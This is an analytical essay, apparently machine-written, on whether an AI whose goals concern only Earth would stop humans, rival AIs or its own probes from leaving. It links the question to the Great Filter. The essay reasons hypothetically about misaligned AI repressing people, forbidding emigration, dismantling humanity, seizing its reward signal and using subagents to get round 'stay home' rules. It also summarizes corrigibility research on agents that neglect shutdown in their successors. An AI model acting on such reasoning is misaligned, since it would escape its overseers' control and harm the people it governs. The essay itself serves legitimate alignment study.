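# Controlling launches, subagents and drifting replicators around a home-bound AI

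## What a home-bound AI is, and why its staying home does not keep everything else home

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilization that visibly spreads through space. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, described nine steps on that path, from a suitable star system through reproducing molecules, cells, sex, many-celled bodies and tool-using animals to present-day humanity, and finally to what he called a colonization explosion, an expansion from star to star at close to the speed of light. About a billion trillion stars are within view, and as far as anyone can tell, none has given rise to such an explosion, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Humanity may be a rare survivor of hard steps that came early, but if a hard step is still to come, something will very probably stop humanity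 too.

Even a small part of the filter would be alarming if it were still to come. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, started from the fact that none of the more than 10^20 visible stars, which are billions of years old, has produced a visible interstellar civilization. The odds that any single star produces one are therefore roughly 1 in 10^20 or worse. If a tenth of that filter on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 10^2, lies ahead, a civilization at humanity's stage has less than a 1% chance of ever starting an expansion.

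Artificial intelligence is a popular candidate for the hard step ahead. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that the rise of superintelligent AI ends technical civilizations, typically within 200 years, before they can settle stably on several planets.

The visibility objection to this is that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) cannot be the Great Filter, because such AIs would themselves expand and be seen. Hanson told his readers to expect a substantial chance of some disaster ahead, but added that the disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". A 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI), took up the remark and concluded that the more confident one is that the filter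 lies ahead, the less one should expect AI to be the main danger. Anyone sure that AI is the main danger should therefore think that most of the filter is already past.

Katja Grace had made the case a couple of years before, in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She argued that an AI that remakes the reachable universe to suit its goals has passed the entire filter, so it cannot be part of it. If anyone else had ever built one, we would already see its effects in our region of space. She also argued from the self-indication assumption (SIA), a principle for reasoning about one's own place in the world that favours hypotheses on which more observers are in one's situation. If humanity is about to produce an expanding AI, no other civilization within view has reached humanity's current stage, whereas many may have if it is not. SIA therefore counts heavily against the hypothesis that humanity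 is about to produce such an AI.

A 2026 post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, still raises this objection, based on two rules of thumb: Earth is nothing special, and present trends continue. It argues that an AI that seized Earth and kept growing would eventually make its star brighten, dim or vanish. If that can happen here, it should have happened in countless other places, but astronomers see no stars changing in this way. The post infers that some limit stops growth, probably before energy use rises by another five to seven powers of ten, and sees no particular reason to think the limit has to do with AI. One reader replied that the lack of such signs is equally strong evidence against civilizations that survived their AI. That seems right, because the observation is evidence against expansion by anyone and so cannot show that AI in particular is harmless.

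All of these writers suppose that the AI expands. Grace says openly that her conclusion applies only to an AI that takes over much of the reachable universe. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of the missing aliens) on his website Reducing Suffering, is a little more guarded and writes that a rogue AI should "in general" colonize space. The usual reply is that some AIs may have no reason to expand. A commenter under the 2012 post imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It wires everyone's brain for constant pleasure, finds a way to blow up the Sun, and shuts itself down with its task complete. Another reader, under the 2026 post, compared people who predict that a superintelligence would consume stars to squirrels who assume that a greater mind would hoard more nuts.

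The reply is hard to fault as a possibility. But to explain why the sky looks empty, it has to hold for nearly every civilization that builds such an AI. Even for a single civilization, it requires more than an AI without cosmic ambitions.

### Goals that end at home

A home-bound AI is a powerful AI whose final goals concern only its home region or its creators. Final goals are the things an agent pursues for their own sake, so a home-bound AI values distant space only as a means, if at all. The home region is the volume of space within which the AI can detect and stop a departure in time. Its size depends on the AI's equipment. An AI with radar on the ground and interceptors in low orbit has a home region that ends a little above the atmosphere, while one with stations as far out as the asteroid belt may have a home region that covers the whole inner Solar System. The AI's goals may well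 concern only part of its home region, such as Earth.

The definition covers what the AI values but not what it does, so a home-bound AI won't necessarily stay home. An AI that cares only about Earth could still find distant matter and energy useful to Earth, and several participants in the 2012 discussion thought it would.

An AI with goals tied to a place responds differently to departing settlers than one with goals tied to people. If an AI's one aim is to keep Earth's forests and oceans as they are, it has no further concern with settlers once their ship leaves the home region, except as a possible threat to the forests. An AI that aims to keep human beings content cares about the settlers just as much after they leave, so it has some reason to hold them back or, failing that, to go with them. Its home is wherever its creators are, so it is home-bound only as long as they are.

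Another of the 2012 commenters described a limiting case in which the AI's goal requires humans, its rules forbid it to create any more, and all the humans are dead. Such an AI has nothing left to do. It will not expand, and it will not stop anything else from expanding, including any machines that the dead civilization left running.

That case also shows the difference between being indifferent to expansion and opposing it. An AI that is indifferent to what others do with distant space has no reason, on that account, to interfere with a launch. It would need a further reason to oppose one. Tomasik considers a civilization that has such a reason because it wants the universe left untouched, much as conservationists want wilderness, and that perhaps hides probes around the galaxy to attack anyone who tries to colonize it. He finds this far-fetched. In any case, an AI of that kind is not home-bound,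 because it values untouched distant space for its own sake. A home-bound AI can oppose departures only on behalf of its home or its creators. For instance, its goal might be that every human stay safe in its care, or it might expect a colony to come back one day with weapons. How much weight such reasons have is a separate question.

### Three claims that sound like one

The suggestion that AI could leave the sky empty by staying at home owes much of its appeal to a slide between three statements:

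1. The AI does not go.
2. Nothing the AI builds goes.
3. Nothing from Earth goes.

The sky stays empty only if nothing from Earth goes out into it. An AI could run on computers buried under a mountain for a billion years and still have sent out a machine to watch for incoming asteroids, and that machine could have built others. Even if nothing the AI makes ever crosses the boundary, a few thousand people with their own ship still could. An astronomer in another galaxy would be affected the same way whichever of them began the expansion.

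Hanson's essay makes this point more generally, about societies rather than AI. He observed that a few individuals are enough to fill a new niche, even when the rest of their species has no interest in it. When Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples, such as those in Europe, eventually filled the gap. He expected the same in space, even if most of humanity's descendants turned inward, because it would be enough for any of them to leave. A home-bound AI on an Earth it does not control resembles China in this example, because others may still leave even if it has no interest in doing so.

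The 2012 discussion came close to saying this about AI. One participant complained that others kept using the word "filter" for anything terrible that might happen to humanity, when a disaster for humans isn't necessarily "a filter that prevents something from Earth colonizing the galaxy". An AI could kill every human and still not be a filter, because one of its own machines escaped. It could also be a filter while treating people kindly forever, if it never let anybody leave.

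An AI that sends nothing out of its star system might still rebuild that system on a scale that telescopes could detect. The discussion under the 2026 post mentions a superintelligence that consumes its creators and then stays inside one or more Dyson spheres, shells of collectors that capture a star's light. Such a shell would still give off nearly all the star's energy as heat. But according to one reader there, dedicated surveys have screened only tens of thousands of candidates for this heat, so a single altered star would be easy to overlook, while a galaxy full of them would not. The visibility objection depends on expansion, so it mostly doesn't apply to an AI that stays in one place, however much it builds there, provided that everything else stays too.

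### Who or what could leave

An offshoot is anything that leaves the home region and can act for itself. A lineage is an offshoot and all its descendants. Possible offshoots fall into three kinds, which differ in who sends them and what an AI would have to do to stop them.

People and rival machines leave for their own reasons. Hanson's example is a slow, self-sufficient interstellar boat whose passengers live and die on the way and whose distant descendants arrive. In 1998 he judged that such boats would already be nearly feasible if humanity were rich enough to build them. A second AI with wider ambitions, built by another company or state, could leave in something much smaller.

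Subagents are separate agents that the AI builds or directs to act on its behalf. For example, one reader objected that the AI told to keep people happy until the Sun dies would not simply shut down, since it could use a few resources to send out probes to make sure that the job was finished and that no passing aliens had revived the Sun. The probe is a real difficulty, although the scene is a joke and another reader treated it as one. The AI's goal does not involve other stars, yet its probe would be travelling to or from one with instructions and some freedom to act on them.

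Replicators are machines that can build working copies of themselves from local materials. Those that travel between stars are also called von Neumann probes. Hanson thought that self-reproducing craft weighing less than a kilogram, with machine intelligence aboard, might be possible within a few centuries. One of these could land on an asteroid, turn some of the rock and metal into copies, and launch the copies towards more stars. Its builder could be people, a rival machine or the home-bound AI itself, and if the home-bound AI built it, it would also be a subagent. Replicators deserve separate treatment because they multiply without any further decision by their maker, and because each round of copying could bring goal drift, a change in what the copies pursue.

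Human spacecraft are already leaving the Solar System. The United States launched Pioneer 10 and 11 and Voyager 1 and 2 in the 1970s, and one of the 2012 commenters took launches of that decade as proof that interstellar travel needs no new breakthrough. That is true if the goal is only to get an object to another star eventually. But these craft do not threaten to fill an empty sky, because they cannot reproduce. However many were launched, none would leave descendants. The departure that matters is an escape, meaning that an offshoot leaves and the AI can no longer recall, disable or catch it before it reproduces elsewhere.

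Perhaps nothing can do this. Another contributor to the same discussion suggested that the smallest set of industries that could sustain itself away from a living planet might be too heavy for any starship, so civilizations would spread only as far as spare parts can reach. Hanson allowed that physics might make interstellar travel much harder than it looks. If either possibility is true, the sky is empty whatever AIs want. A home-bound AI helps explain the empty sky only if escape is possible and something prevents it.

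Hanson expected expansion as long as a society has enough internal competition for many of its members to hold, and act on, views of their own. He wrote that ending this competition would take global control, which implies at least a strong world government with a say over child-bearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas. A powerful AI might be able to exert that kind of control, but one that is merely uninterested in space might never try. Ships, rival machines and replicators would then leave when they were ready. In this report, policing means everything the AI does to prevent, limit or undo departures. What a home-bound AI means for the empty sky depends on whether goals that end at home require it to police departures, and on how policing would change the chance that something from Earth expands anyway.

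## Whether a home-bound AI has reason to stop people and rival machines from leaving

A home-bound AI would stop a ship only for the sake of its home or its creators. The argument that it has reason to do so rests on three premises:

1. Those who leave, or their descendants, could later affect what the AI cares about.
2. The expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping them.
3. Stopping them is far cheaper before they leave than afterwards.

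Without the last premise, the AI could wait, because most travellers would presumably never cause it trouble and it could deal with the few who did.

The AI has options besides a ban. It could ignore a departure, permit it on conditions such as being allowed to inspect the cargo first, or send a copy of itself or another agent along. Only a ban would keep the travellers at home, and sending an agent along would add the AI's own machines to the expansion.

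### Why a world government might ban colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson makes a similar argument about human rulers. He suggests that a strong world government is likely within a few centuries, and that people will want it to manage their largest problems. Many already want global limits on economic competition and population growth. Some also fear that unchecked evolution will give their descendants very different values, or even produce agents without consciousness. Hanson expects artificial life to greatly speed up natural selection, so these problems would grow just as a government able to manage them took shape.

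An independent colony could undo that government's work. Its population could grow rapidly, its values could drift, and its industries could outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of the people in charge. They could try to control colonies, but a colony that needed approval from light years away would wait years for each answer. Giving distant colonists an equal say would slow the whole government down. Even if the government controlled every other colony, one that broke free and kept expanding could cancel out that success. Hanson concludes that the authorities may be "strongly tempted to simply ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limits".

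An AI would share only some of these motives. It would find distant colonies just as hard to govern, because its signals travel no faster than anyone else's. It would not share the concern for status. A president may resent a colony that makes the presidency less important, but an AI whose goal is the health of Earth's oceans loses nothing by becoming one power among many, as long as the oceans are safe. Economic competition also matters little to an AI that runs Earth, since it can refuse to trade, and crowding on a planet around another star does not make Earth more crowded.

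Why value drift matters to a home-bound AI depends on its goal. An AI that guards a place objects to changes in settlers' beliefs only because they make it harder to predict whether the settlers will attack. An AI that serves its creators may see drift among their descendants as a harm it should prevent.

So a home-bound AI has fewer reasons than Hanson's government to forbid departures, and those that remain mostly concern security. But it might find a ban easier to maintain, because an AI with a fixed goal could keep the same policy for as long as it runs, while human governments fall and voters change their minds.

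### What could come back

The most dangerous thing settlers could send back is probably another AI. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even an AI with goals it can fully satisfy may see humans as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about humans who have just built their first superintelligence. Both discuss people on Earth, but people who leave are harder to watch, and even contented settlers could have descendants who learn to build a rival.

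Cruder weapons would also work. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that space colonies could go to war with Earth and that someone could steer asteroids into it. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, disputes much of the book but accepts that an asteroid used as a weapon could cause extinctions. Any ship fast enough to reach the nearest stars within decades is itself a weapon. At a quarter of the speed of light, a thousand-tonne ship has about 3 × 10^21 joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to some 700,000 megatons of TNT.

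Torres and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković disagree about whether settlers would ever use such weapons. Torres predicted in *Nautilus* in 2018 that settlers on different worlds would evolve, and re-engineer themselves, into separate species with separate cultures. They might stop understanding one another, or even doubt that the others were conscious. Neighbours who cannot trust each other arm themselves, and each mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

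Within a country, a government with a monopoly on force can break this spiral. Torres thinks no government could do this across interstellar distances. The star Gliese 581 is 20.4 light years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about eighty years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another twenty to come back. Deterrence would fail too, because there would be so many species that a victim might not know whom to strike in return. A colony might therefore attack first out of fear that another was about to.

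The philosopher John Danaher set this argument out step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). He thinks it shows at most that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He suspects that isolation would make war less likely, since colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about.

Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, adds the military argument that an attacker would have to carry everything across light years, while the defenders would be orders of magnitude better at scouting, supplying and concentrating their forces. An attacker who wanted resources could take one of the billions of undefended stars instead. Ćirković makes an exception for a large gap in technology, but thinks one very unlikely between two branches of humanity.

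He also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, which non-biological minds would leave behind. That is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, in which an AI bent on building spaceships easily defeats one bent on making paperclips and fills the universe with its own values. This is also selection, and it favours AIs that expand over those that stay home.

Ćirković's military argument is stronger, but a home-bound AI might not be able to rely on it forever. A lineage with ten thousand star systems could pull far ahead of an AI that had kept to one. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests a limit to that lead, since a civilization may eventually invent every major technology. It adds that widespread settlement of space could make defence permanently stronger than attack. If so, an AI with a single planet to guard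 could let settlers go, even though it could probably never bring them back by force.

Ćirković expects fanatics of the far future to spread their ideas by radio signals or self-reproducing software, because that would be much easier than conquest. He means this as reassurance and expects defences to improve, as they do against computer viruses. But an offshoot could attack home sooner with a hostile signal than with a fleet, since the signal travels at the speed of light and takes few resources to send.

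### Dangers that no defence could stop

Defence is no help against a danger that destroys everything it reaches. Torres mentions the speculation that the universe is in a metastable state and could drop into a more stable one if something disturbed it strongly enough. If so, a suicidal cult with a powerful particle accelerator might start a bubble of destruction that would grow at the speed of light. The bubble would reach Earth without warning, and the cult would not need to know that Earth existed.

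Some writers on the far future have built a general argument on such dangers, usually adding self-replicating weapons and undiscovered physics, and call it the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Settling many worlds protects a civilization against disasters that can strike only one world at a time, such as an asteroid or a plague. But each settled star system is also another place where somebody could set off a disaster that reaches everyone. Supporters of the hypothesis have therefore proposed banning interstellar travel until there is some way to govern the settlers.

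Over a long enough period, even a very unlikely disaster can become almost certain. Suppose each settled system has a one in a trillion chance per year of causing such a disaster. Over five billion years, a single system has about a 0.5% chance of causing one. With a thousand systems, the expected number of disasters is five, and the chance of at least one is about 99%.

This calculation assumes that each system carries an independent risk that never falls. If the settlers all relied on the same careful AI, or agreed that nobody should run such experiments, the risks would not add up this way. Triggering the disaster might also take the energy of an entire star, which a small colony could not supply. It may even be physically impossible, as Ćirković calls the claim that the vacuum is metastable pure speculation. Still, if a disaster like this is possible, the home-bound AI cannot protect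 its home with local defenses alone. It has to influence what happens elsewhere, which will be harder once anyone has left.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

For other dangers, the AI can compare what it would lose by banning departures with what it should expect to lose by allowing them. Let p be the chance that an offshoot or its descendants one day threaten the home, H the loss if they succeed, D the loss from fending them off then, and C the loss from stopping departures now. If the AI allows departures and a threat arises, it will either defend itself or accept the harm, whichever loses less, so its expected loss is p times the smaller of H and D. A ban is worthwhile only if C is less than that.

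Stopping a ship early can therefore take far fewer resources than dealing with it later and still be a waste. Suppose that fending off an attack takes a hundred times the resources of preventing a launch, but only one offshoot in a thousand ever attacks. Waiting then uses, on average, a tenth of the resources that prevention does. If one in ten attacks, waiting uses ten times as much as prevention. This assumes that the AI would see an attack coming and that its defences would work, which nobody could promise for an attack millions of years away.

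To enforce a ban on leaving, the AI would need the means to stop a ship, and it would also have to watch everyone who might build one, for as long as anyone could. A reader of Hanson's essay called North Korea the country with the strictest limits on emigration, pointed out that people still escape from it, and wondered what kind of tyranny could bring the number down to zero forever. A ban could also lead people who had never thought of harming the AI to consider it.

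Danaher objects to this reasoning when the probabilities are tiny. If a barely plausible catastrophe justifies drastic action, then many everyday activities also call for extreme caution, and people who reason this way are the most likely to strike first against an imagined enemy. That seems sound as advice to humans, but it is less reassuring as a prediction about a home-bound AI, which may have little else to do with its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that only wants to paint one car red. Once the car is red, it could still spend energy on checking the colour and building defences against anyone repainting it. For an AI like that, C is close to zero, so almost any p would be large enough to justify a ban.

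### Letting rivals go

A rival AI that wants to expand to other stars presents a harder choice than a ship of human settlers, because it may be able to fight. A war on Earth could destroy what the home-bound AI wants to protect. Exile seems better for both, since the rival gets the rest of the galaxy and the home-bound AI keeps the Solar System, which is nearly everything each wanted.

But the rival would end up controlling vastly more than the AI it left behind, and nobody could then hold it to the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about humans who hope that an AI will leave for space and spare them. The AI could take Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere. It would give up little by sparing Earth, but it would still need a reason to do so. A home-bound AI would likewise depend on an exiled rival having a reason to spare it. Exile makes sense for the home-bound AI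 if it has only a short future to protect or expects to lose the war. It should stop the rival if it is strong enough to do so and has a long future to protect.

The choice also arises with an AI that would let people leave but tries to prevent rival machines. The physicist Max Tegmark describes something close to this in his book *Life 3.0*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* summarizes his "Gatekeeper" as a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another one. It could stop a ship that carried a rival AI and let a ship of settlers leave, but the settlers could build a rival once they arrived. The Gatekeeper would have to keep them at home, make sure that they could never build one, or go with them.

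### The same fears at home

Ćirković's sharpest objection to Torres is that the argument against colonizing space also applies to life on Earth. In his summary, the argument is that colonizing space leads to diversity, which leads to war and suffering, so humanity should not do it. But diversity will also grow on Earth as people gain more freedom and more control over their own minds and bodies. Enemies on Earth are within easy reach of each other, so conflict should be easier there than between stars. Anyone who accepts the argument would therefore have to suppress diversity on Earth too, by force if necessary. Ćirković finds this repugnant. In a footnote he adds that much the same may be true of a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes all the most important decisions in the world.

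This is a good reason for humans not to build such an AI, but it does not show that the AI would let people leave. A misaligned AI might not share Ćirković's love of freedom, and might accept the conclusion and repress people at home too.

The AI could consistently tolerate a great deal of variety at home and still ban departures. It can notice a dangerous movement on Earth and step in, but it might lose that ability once the movement had left. People under its rule might have an easy life with only departure forbidden, though their freedom would depend on how closely the AI had to watch them to enforce the ban.

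According to Crawford, Deudney argues that letting people leave endangers freedom, because a world government with no outside enemies has little need to concentrate force, while colonies would give it enemies and so push it towards tyranny. Crawford's answer is to make each colony part of a federation from the start, with guaranteed rights and control over its own affairs. The equivalent for an AI would be to permit colonies but go with them, which a home-bound AI would do only if its goals gave it a reason.

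### Four home-bound AIs

An AI that cares only about Earth's surface for the next hundred years has little reason to stop a starship. Epsilon Eridani is 10.5 light years away, and at a quarter of the speed of light the trip takes 42 years each way. Settlers could return to attack within the century only if they left in its first sixteen years and spent no time building anything. A return trip to Gliese 581 would take more than 160 years. The AI might even help a rival AI leave for the stars. But settlers on Mars or in the asteroid belt could redirect an asteroid toward Earth within the century, so the AI would probably let them go on condition that they had no means of doing so. Even if it banned all departures, the ban would end with the century, so it would do little to keep space unsettled.

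If the AI guards Earth until the Sun dies, about five billion years from now, distance no longer protects it. A ship travelling at one percent of the speed of light can cross the galaxy in roughly ten million years, so there is time for five hundred crossings. The AI also cannot predict what the travellers' descendants will want after a million generations. If Earth is the only source of interstellar travellers, as Torres assumes, the AI has a stronger reason to forbid departures, because a ban would remove nearly all the danger from space that anyone could cause on purpose.

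A home-bound AI that stops others from leaving might still end up expanding itself, for the sake of defence. Hanson believes that aggressively expanding aliens exist and that humanity's descendants, if they last, will meet them in roughly a billion years. He admits that a civilization that had banned expansion would then be at a great disadvantage, but thinks that a government might ignore so distant a problem. An AI planning for the next five billion years could not ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with even one thing to defend until the end of time would want the universe's resources, to build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later.

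An AI that has taken control of its own reward signal, the number that measures how well it is doing, would be protecting something much smaller. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* warns that an AI built around a reward button might fill the Solar System with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Such an AI could hardly stay home-bound, because storing a larger number always takes more memory. But if the signal has a maximum, the AI only has to hold the signal there and keep the hardware safe.

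A computer is easier to hide and armour than a planet, so this AI could defend itself with less effort than the guardian of Earth. Whether it should stop departures depends on how it values the future. If it discounts later reward by 1% a year, a loss five hundred years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same loss today, so it can ignore anyone bound for a distant star. If it does not discount, it should forbid any departure that could lead to another superintelligence. However, people who stay are a more immediate danger to it than people who leave. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that an AI would probably find it easier to dismantle humanity than to build everything robustly enough to withstand the next superintelligence humans made. Dismantling humanity would also remove any need to police human departures.

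The hardest case is an AI that serves its creators wherever they are, because it cannot ignore anyone who leaves. The wars between colonies that Torres describes would matter to it even if they never came near Earth. So would tyranny inside a colony. Crawford reports that Deudney thinks such tyranny is likely because the space environment favours totalitarian rule.

Whether this AI should stop people from leaving depends on what serving them means. If it means giving them what they want, banning departures would fail those who want to leave. An AI meant to keep people safe, however, seems to have reason to ban departures, and also to persuade people that they never wanted to go. People argued about this in 2001, in a mailing-list exchange titled *Sysop vs. Liberty*. The Sysop was a proposed guardian AI that would run the world much as a system operator runs a computer network. One participant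 asked whether people could create a universe of their own and leave the Sysop "irrevocably behind".

Within the Solar System, the AI could let people leave and still look after them. Crawford notes that a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. He argues from this that one federal government could cover all the planets, and one AI could probably do the same. Between stars, messages take years. Ćirković compares these delays to those of ancient empires. An empire can survive slow messages, but a guardian AI that learned of an epidemic four years late could do little to help. To look after people beyond the Solar System, the AI would have to send a copy of itself that could act alone.

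How far the AI would spread depends on who counts as a creator. If its goal covers only a thousand named people, it needs at most a thousand copies, and its task ends when those people die. If the goal also covers their descendants, every new colony and every ship a colony sends out needs a copy. The AI would then spread as fast as people do, and from a distance its expansion would look the same as that of an AI that had aimed to settle other stars from the beginning. The settlers might eventually change so much that the AI no longer regarded them as its creators' descendants. Its copies could then stop following them, and the settlers would go on expanding without a guardian.

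The AI could forbid departures, which would keep everyone where it could look after them itself. It could instead follow the people who leave. That would respect their wish to go, but the AI would have to trust copies of itself, light years away, to go on caring about the same people in the same way. It should follow if it trusts the copies completely, and keep everyone at home if it doesn't and safety matters more to it than its creators' wishes.

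## The AI's own subagents beyond Earth

An AI that cares only about a place has no reason to follow people into space, but it may still send machines there to fetch materials, give early warning of an attack, fight off attackers, or make sure its task is done.

### Reasons to reach beyond home

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom made the general argument that a superintelligence would find resources from elsewhere useful even if its final goals concerned only a small volume of space, such as the one its home planet occupies. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using what lies inside that volume, and to build ever stronger fortifications around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but Bostrom expected that getting more resources would also take less and less effort, so the AI might never stop acquiring them.

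Self-copying machines are the main reason to expect falling costs. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) draws on an earlier calculation that one solar system has enough resources to send colonizing devices to nearly every solar system in a large part of the visible universe. Each new system would require few resources, and only for a short time.

It is less clear that an AI with modest goals would ever run short of resources at home. Gertz (2020), in *There's No Place Like Home (In Our Own Solar System)*, notes that Earth receives only about a billionth of the Sun's light, and that one metallic asteroid, Psyche, may hold a million times as much metal as people have ever mined. An AI that looks after forests and oceans could multiply its energy supply many millions of times over before it needed a second star.

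The AI could get more computation from these supplies by waiting. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule could eventually power about 10^30 times as much computation as it does now. Earth's mass, converted to energy at that point, would power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe converted today. But the full gain is more than a trillion years away. If the AI's task ends with the Sun, in about five billion years, the background temperature of space will have fallen by only about a quarter.

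Security is a stronger motive than supply. If an outpost ten light years from Earth spots an attacker passing at half the speed of light, the warning reaches Earth in ten years and the ship arrives in twenty, so Earth has ten years to prepare. If the attacker travels at 99% of the speed of light, the same outpost gives Earth about five weeks. Ten years' notice of such a ship would require an outpost about 990 light years away. A telescope on Earth would give the same notice if it could see the ship at that distance, so outposts help only against attackers too faint to see from Earth.

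An AI's desire for certainty may have no limit. One reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* considered the AI told to keep everyone on Earth happy for as long as the Sun lasts, and expected it to send out probes after destroying the Sun. The reader assumed that the AI was maximizing its probability of success and that probes took few resources. On those assumptions, one more probe is always worth sending, because no amount of checking brings the chance of failure to exactly zero.

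To avoid this, other readers suggested either giving the goal a small, bounded condition for success or designing the AI to treat its use of matter and energy as a penalty. A bounded condition is not enough, because an AI can still seek as much certainty as possible that even a tiny task is complete. The AI must also stop trying to reduce the remaining doubt at some point.

Bostrom's argument leaves out a risk that could provide such a stopping point. A probe can come back as an enemy, for the same reasons settlers can. Suppose the AI's task has a one in a thousand chance of failing, each probe halves the remaining chance, and each probe also has a one in a million chance of going wrong and wrecking the task. The ninth probe lowers the chance of failure by about two in a million, so it is worth sending. The tenth lowers it by slightly less than one in a million, so it isn't. This risk may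 therefore lead an AI to send very few probes, but only if it doesn't trust them completely.

### How far the motive extends

Even complete trust would not justify expanding forever. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out where the benefit to home ends. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.6 billion light years. Olson calls this distance R_max and treats it as a budget. (All the distances are on a map that grows with the universe, so that galaxies keep their places on it.)

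A ship that travels a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Once the ship has founded a colony, each signal between the colony and home uses up another R. If R_n is the greatest distance at which n signals can still pass back and forth, one after another, then

R_n / v + n R_n = R_max, and therefore R_n = v R_max / (1 + v n).

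For n = 0, this gives v R_max, the farthest the ship can get. For n = 1, it gives the distance of the farthest colony that can send a message home. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable volume within R_1 is (R_1 / R_0)^3, or 1 / (1 + v)^3. As v approaches the speed of light, this share falls to one eighth, and colonies in the other seven eighths can never send a message home.

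| Speed of expansion, as a fraction of light speed | Farthest reachable distance, in billions of light years | Farthest colony that can signal home, in billions of light years | Share of reachable volume beyond that colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.26 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Close to 1 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 87.5% |

A colony beyond the line is worthless to an AI that cares only about home. No signal from there can reach home, so the colony can send nothing back. It has no defensive use either, because no attacker from there can reach home. Olson concludes that such an AI would presumably stop at the line, since going further would use resources and bring no benefit. If the AI wants materials, it should stop sooner. Cargo returns at the speed of a ship, so the round trip takes 2R/v, and the AI can collect only from half as far away as its ships can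 reach.

This limit does almost nothing to keep the sky empty, because it is billions of light years away, while the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light years across. An AI that expanded to Olson's line would take over a vast number of galaxies, and astronomers in other galaxies could see it about as easily as an AI that aimed to take over the whole universe.

A deadline restricts the AI much more. If its task ends in T years, a probe has to arrive and report within that time, so it can go no farther than vT / (1 + v) light years, where v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI that cares about Earth for only the next hundred years can hear from probes up to nine light years away. An AI that guards Earth until the Sun dies can hear from probes roughly 400 million light years away.

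Olson also warns that stopping at the line requires the whole expansion to keep to one purpose across cosmic distances and times. If each newly settled galaxy found its own reasons to settle the next, the expansion would cross the line without slowing down, whether or not the colonies' goals had drifted.

### Whether "stay home" covers what the AI builds

A rule against leaving might seem to prevent all this. Whether it does depends on the wording:

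1. Stay inside the home region.
2. Stay inside the home region, and build only agents that follow this same rule.
3. See to it that nothing from Earth leaves the home region.

The first rule leaves the AI free to direct ten thousand mining ships by radio. *Tackling the subagent problem*, a post on LessWrong, explains that an AI could achieve many possible goals by building a powerful subagent that takes over everything nearby, which tends to get round restrictions such as "don't move out of this space". An exact copy of the AI would at least have the same rule, but it would be no use on a starship because it would refuse to leave the home region. The AI therefore has a reason to build something different.

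The second rule resembles a requirement from research on corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) listed five things they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. The fourth was that it should build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands. They then examined a promising design and found that it fails this requirement entirely.

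The design gives the agent a normal goal, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S. As long as nobody presses the button, the agent's score is U_N. If somebody presses it, the score is U_S plus a correction:

correction = (expected U_N if nobody presses the button) − (expected U_S if somebody does).

On average, the agent then scores the same either way, so it will put no effort into changing the chance that someone presses the button. But it will also put no effort into making sure that it can shut down properly. Soares and colleagues imagine this agent writing the control software for heavy machinery at the start of a construction project. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. If the agent skips that work, its expected U_S falls, but the correction subtracts less by exactly the same amount. Skipping the work also raises its expected U_N. The agent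 therefore leaves the stop function out, however little work that saves and however much harm a runaway machine would do.

A rule about space could go wrong in the same way. If the AI stays home only because its designers compensate it for what it gives up by staying, it has no reason to put any effort into making its mining ships obey the rule too.

Requiring inheritance above all else creates a different problem, which is excessive checking. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with that instruction might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A home-bound AI might similarly send inspectors after its probes, and then more inspectors to check the first ones.

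Later work has made some progress. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives conditions under which an agent has its own incentive not to build subagents that nobody can stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) adds a penalty for creating any agent that would resist correction or could create others that would. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain from creating one. Hudson proves that corrigibility then passes from each agent to the next, with no loss of performance as long as nobody requests a change.

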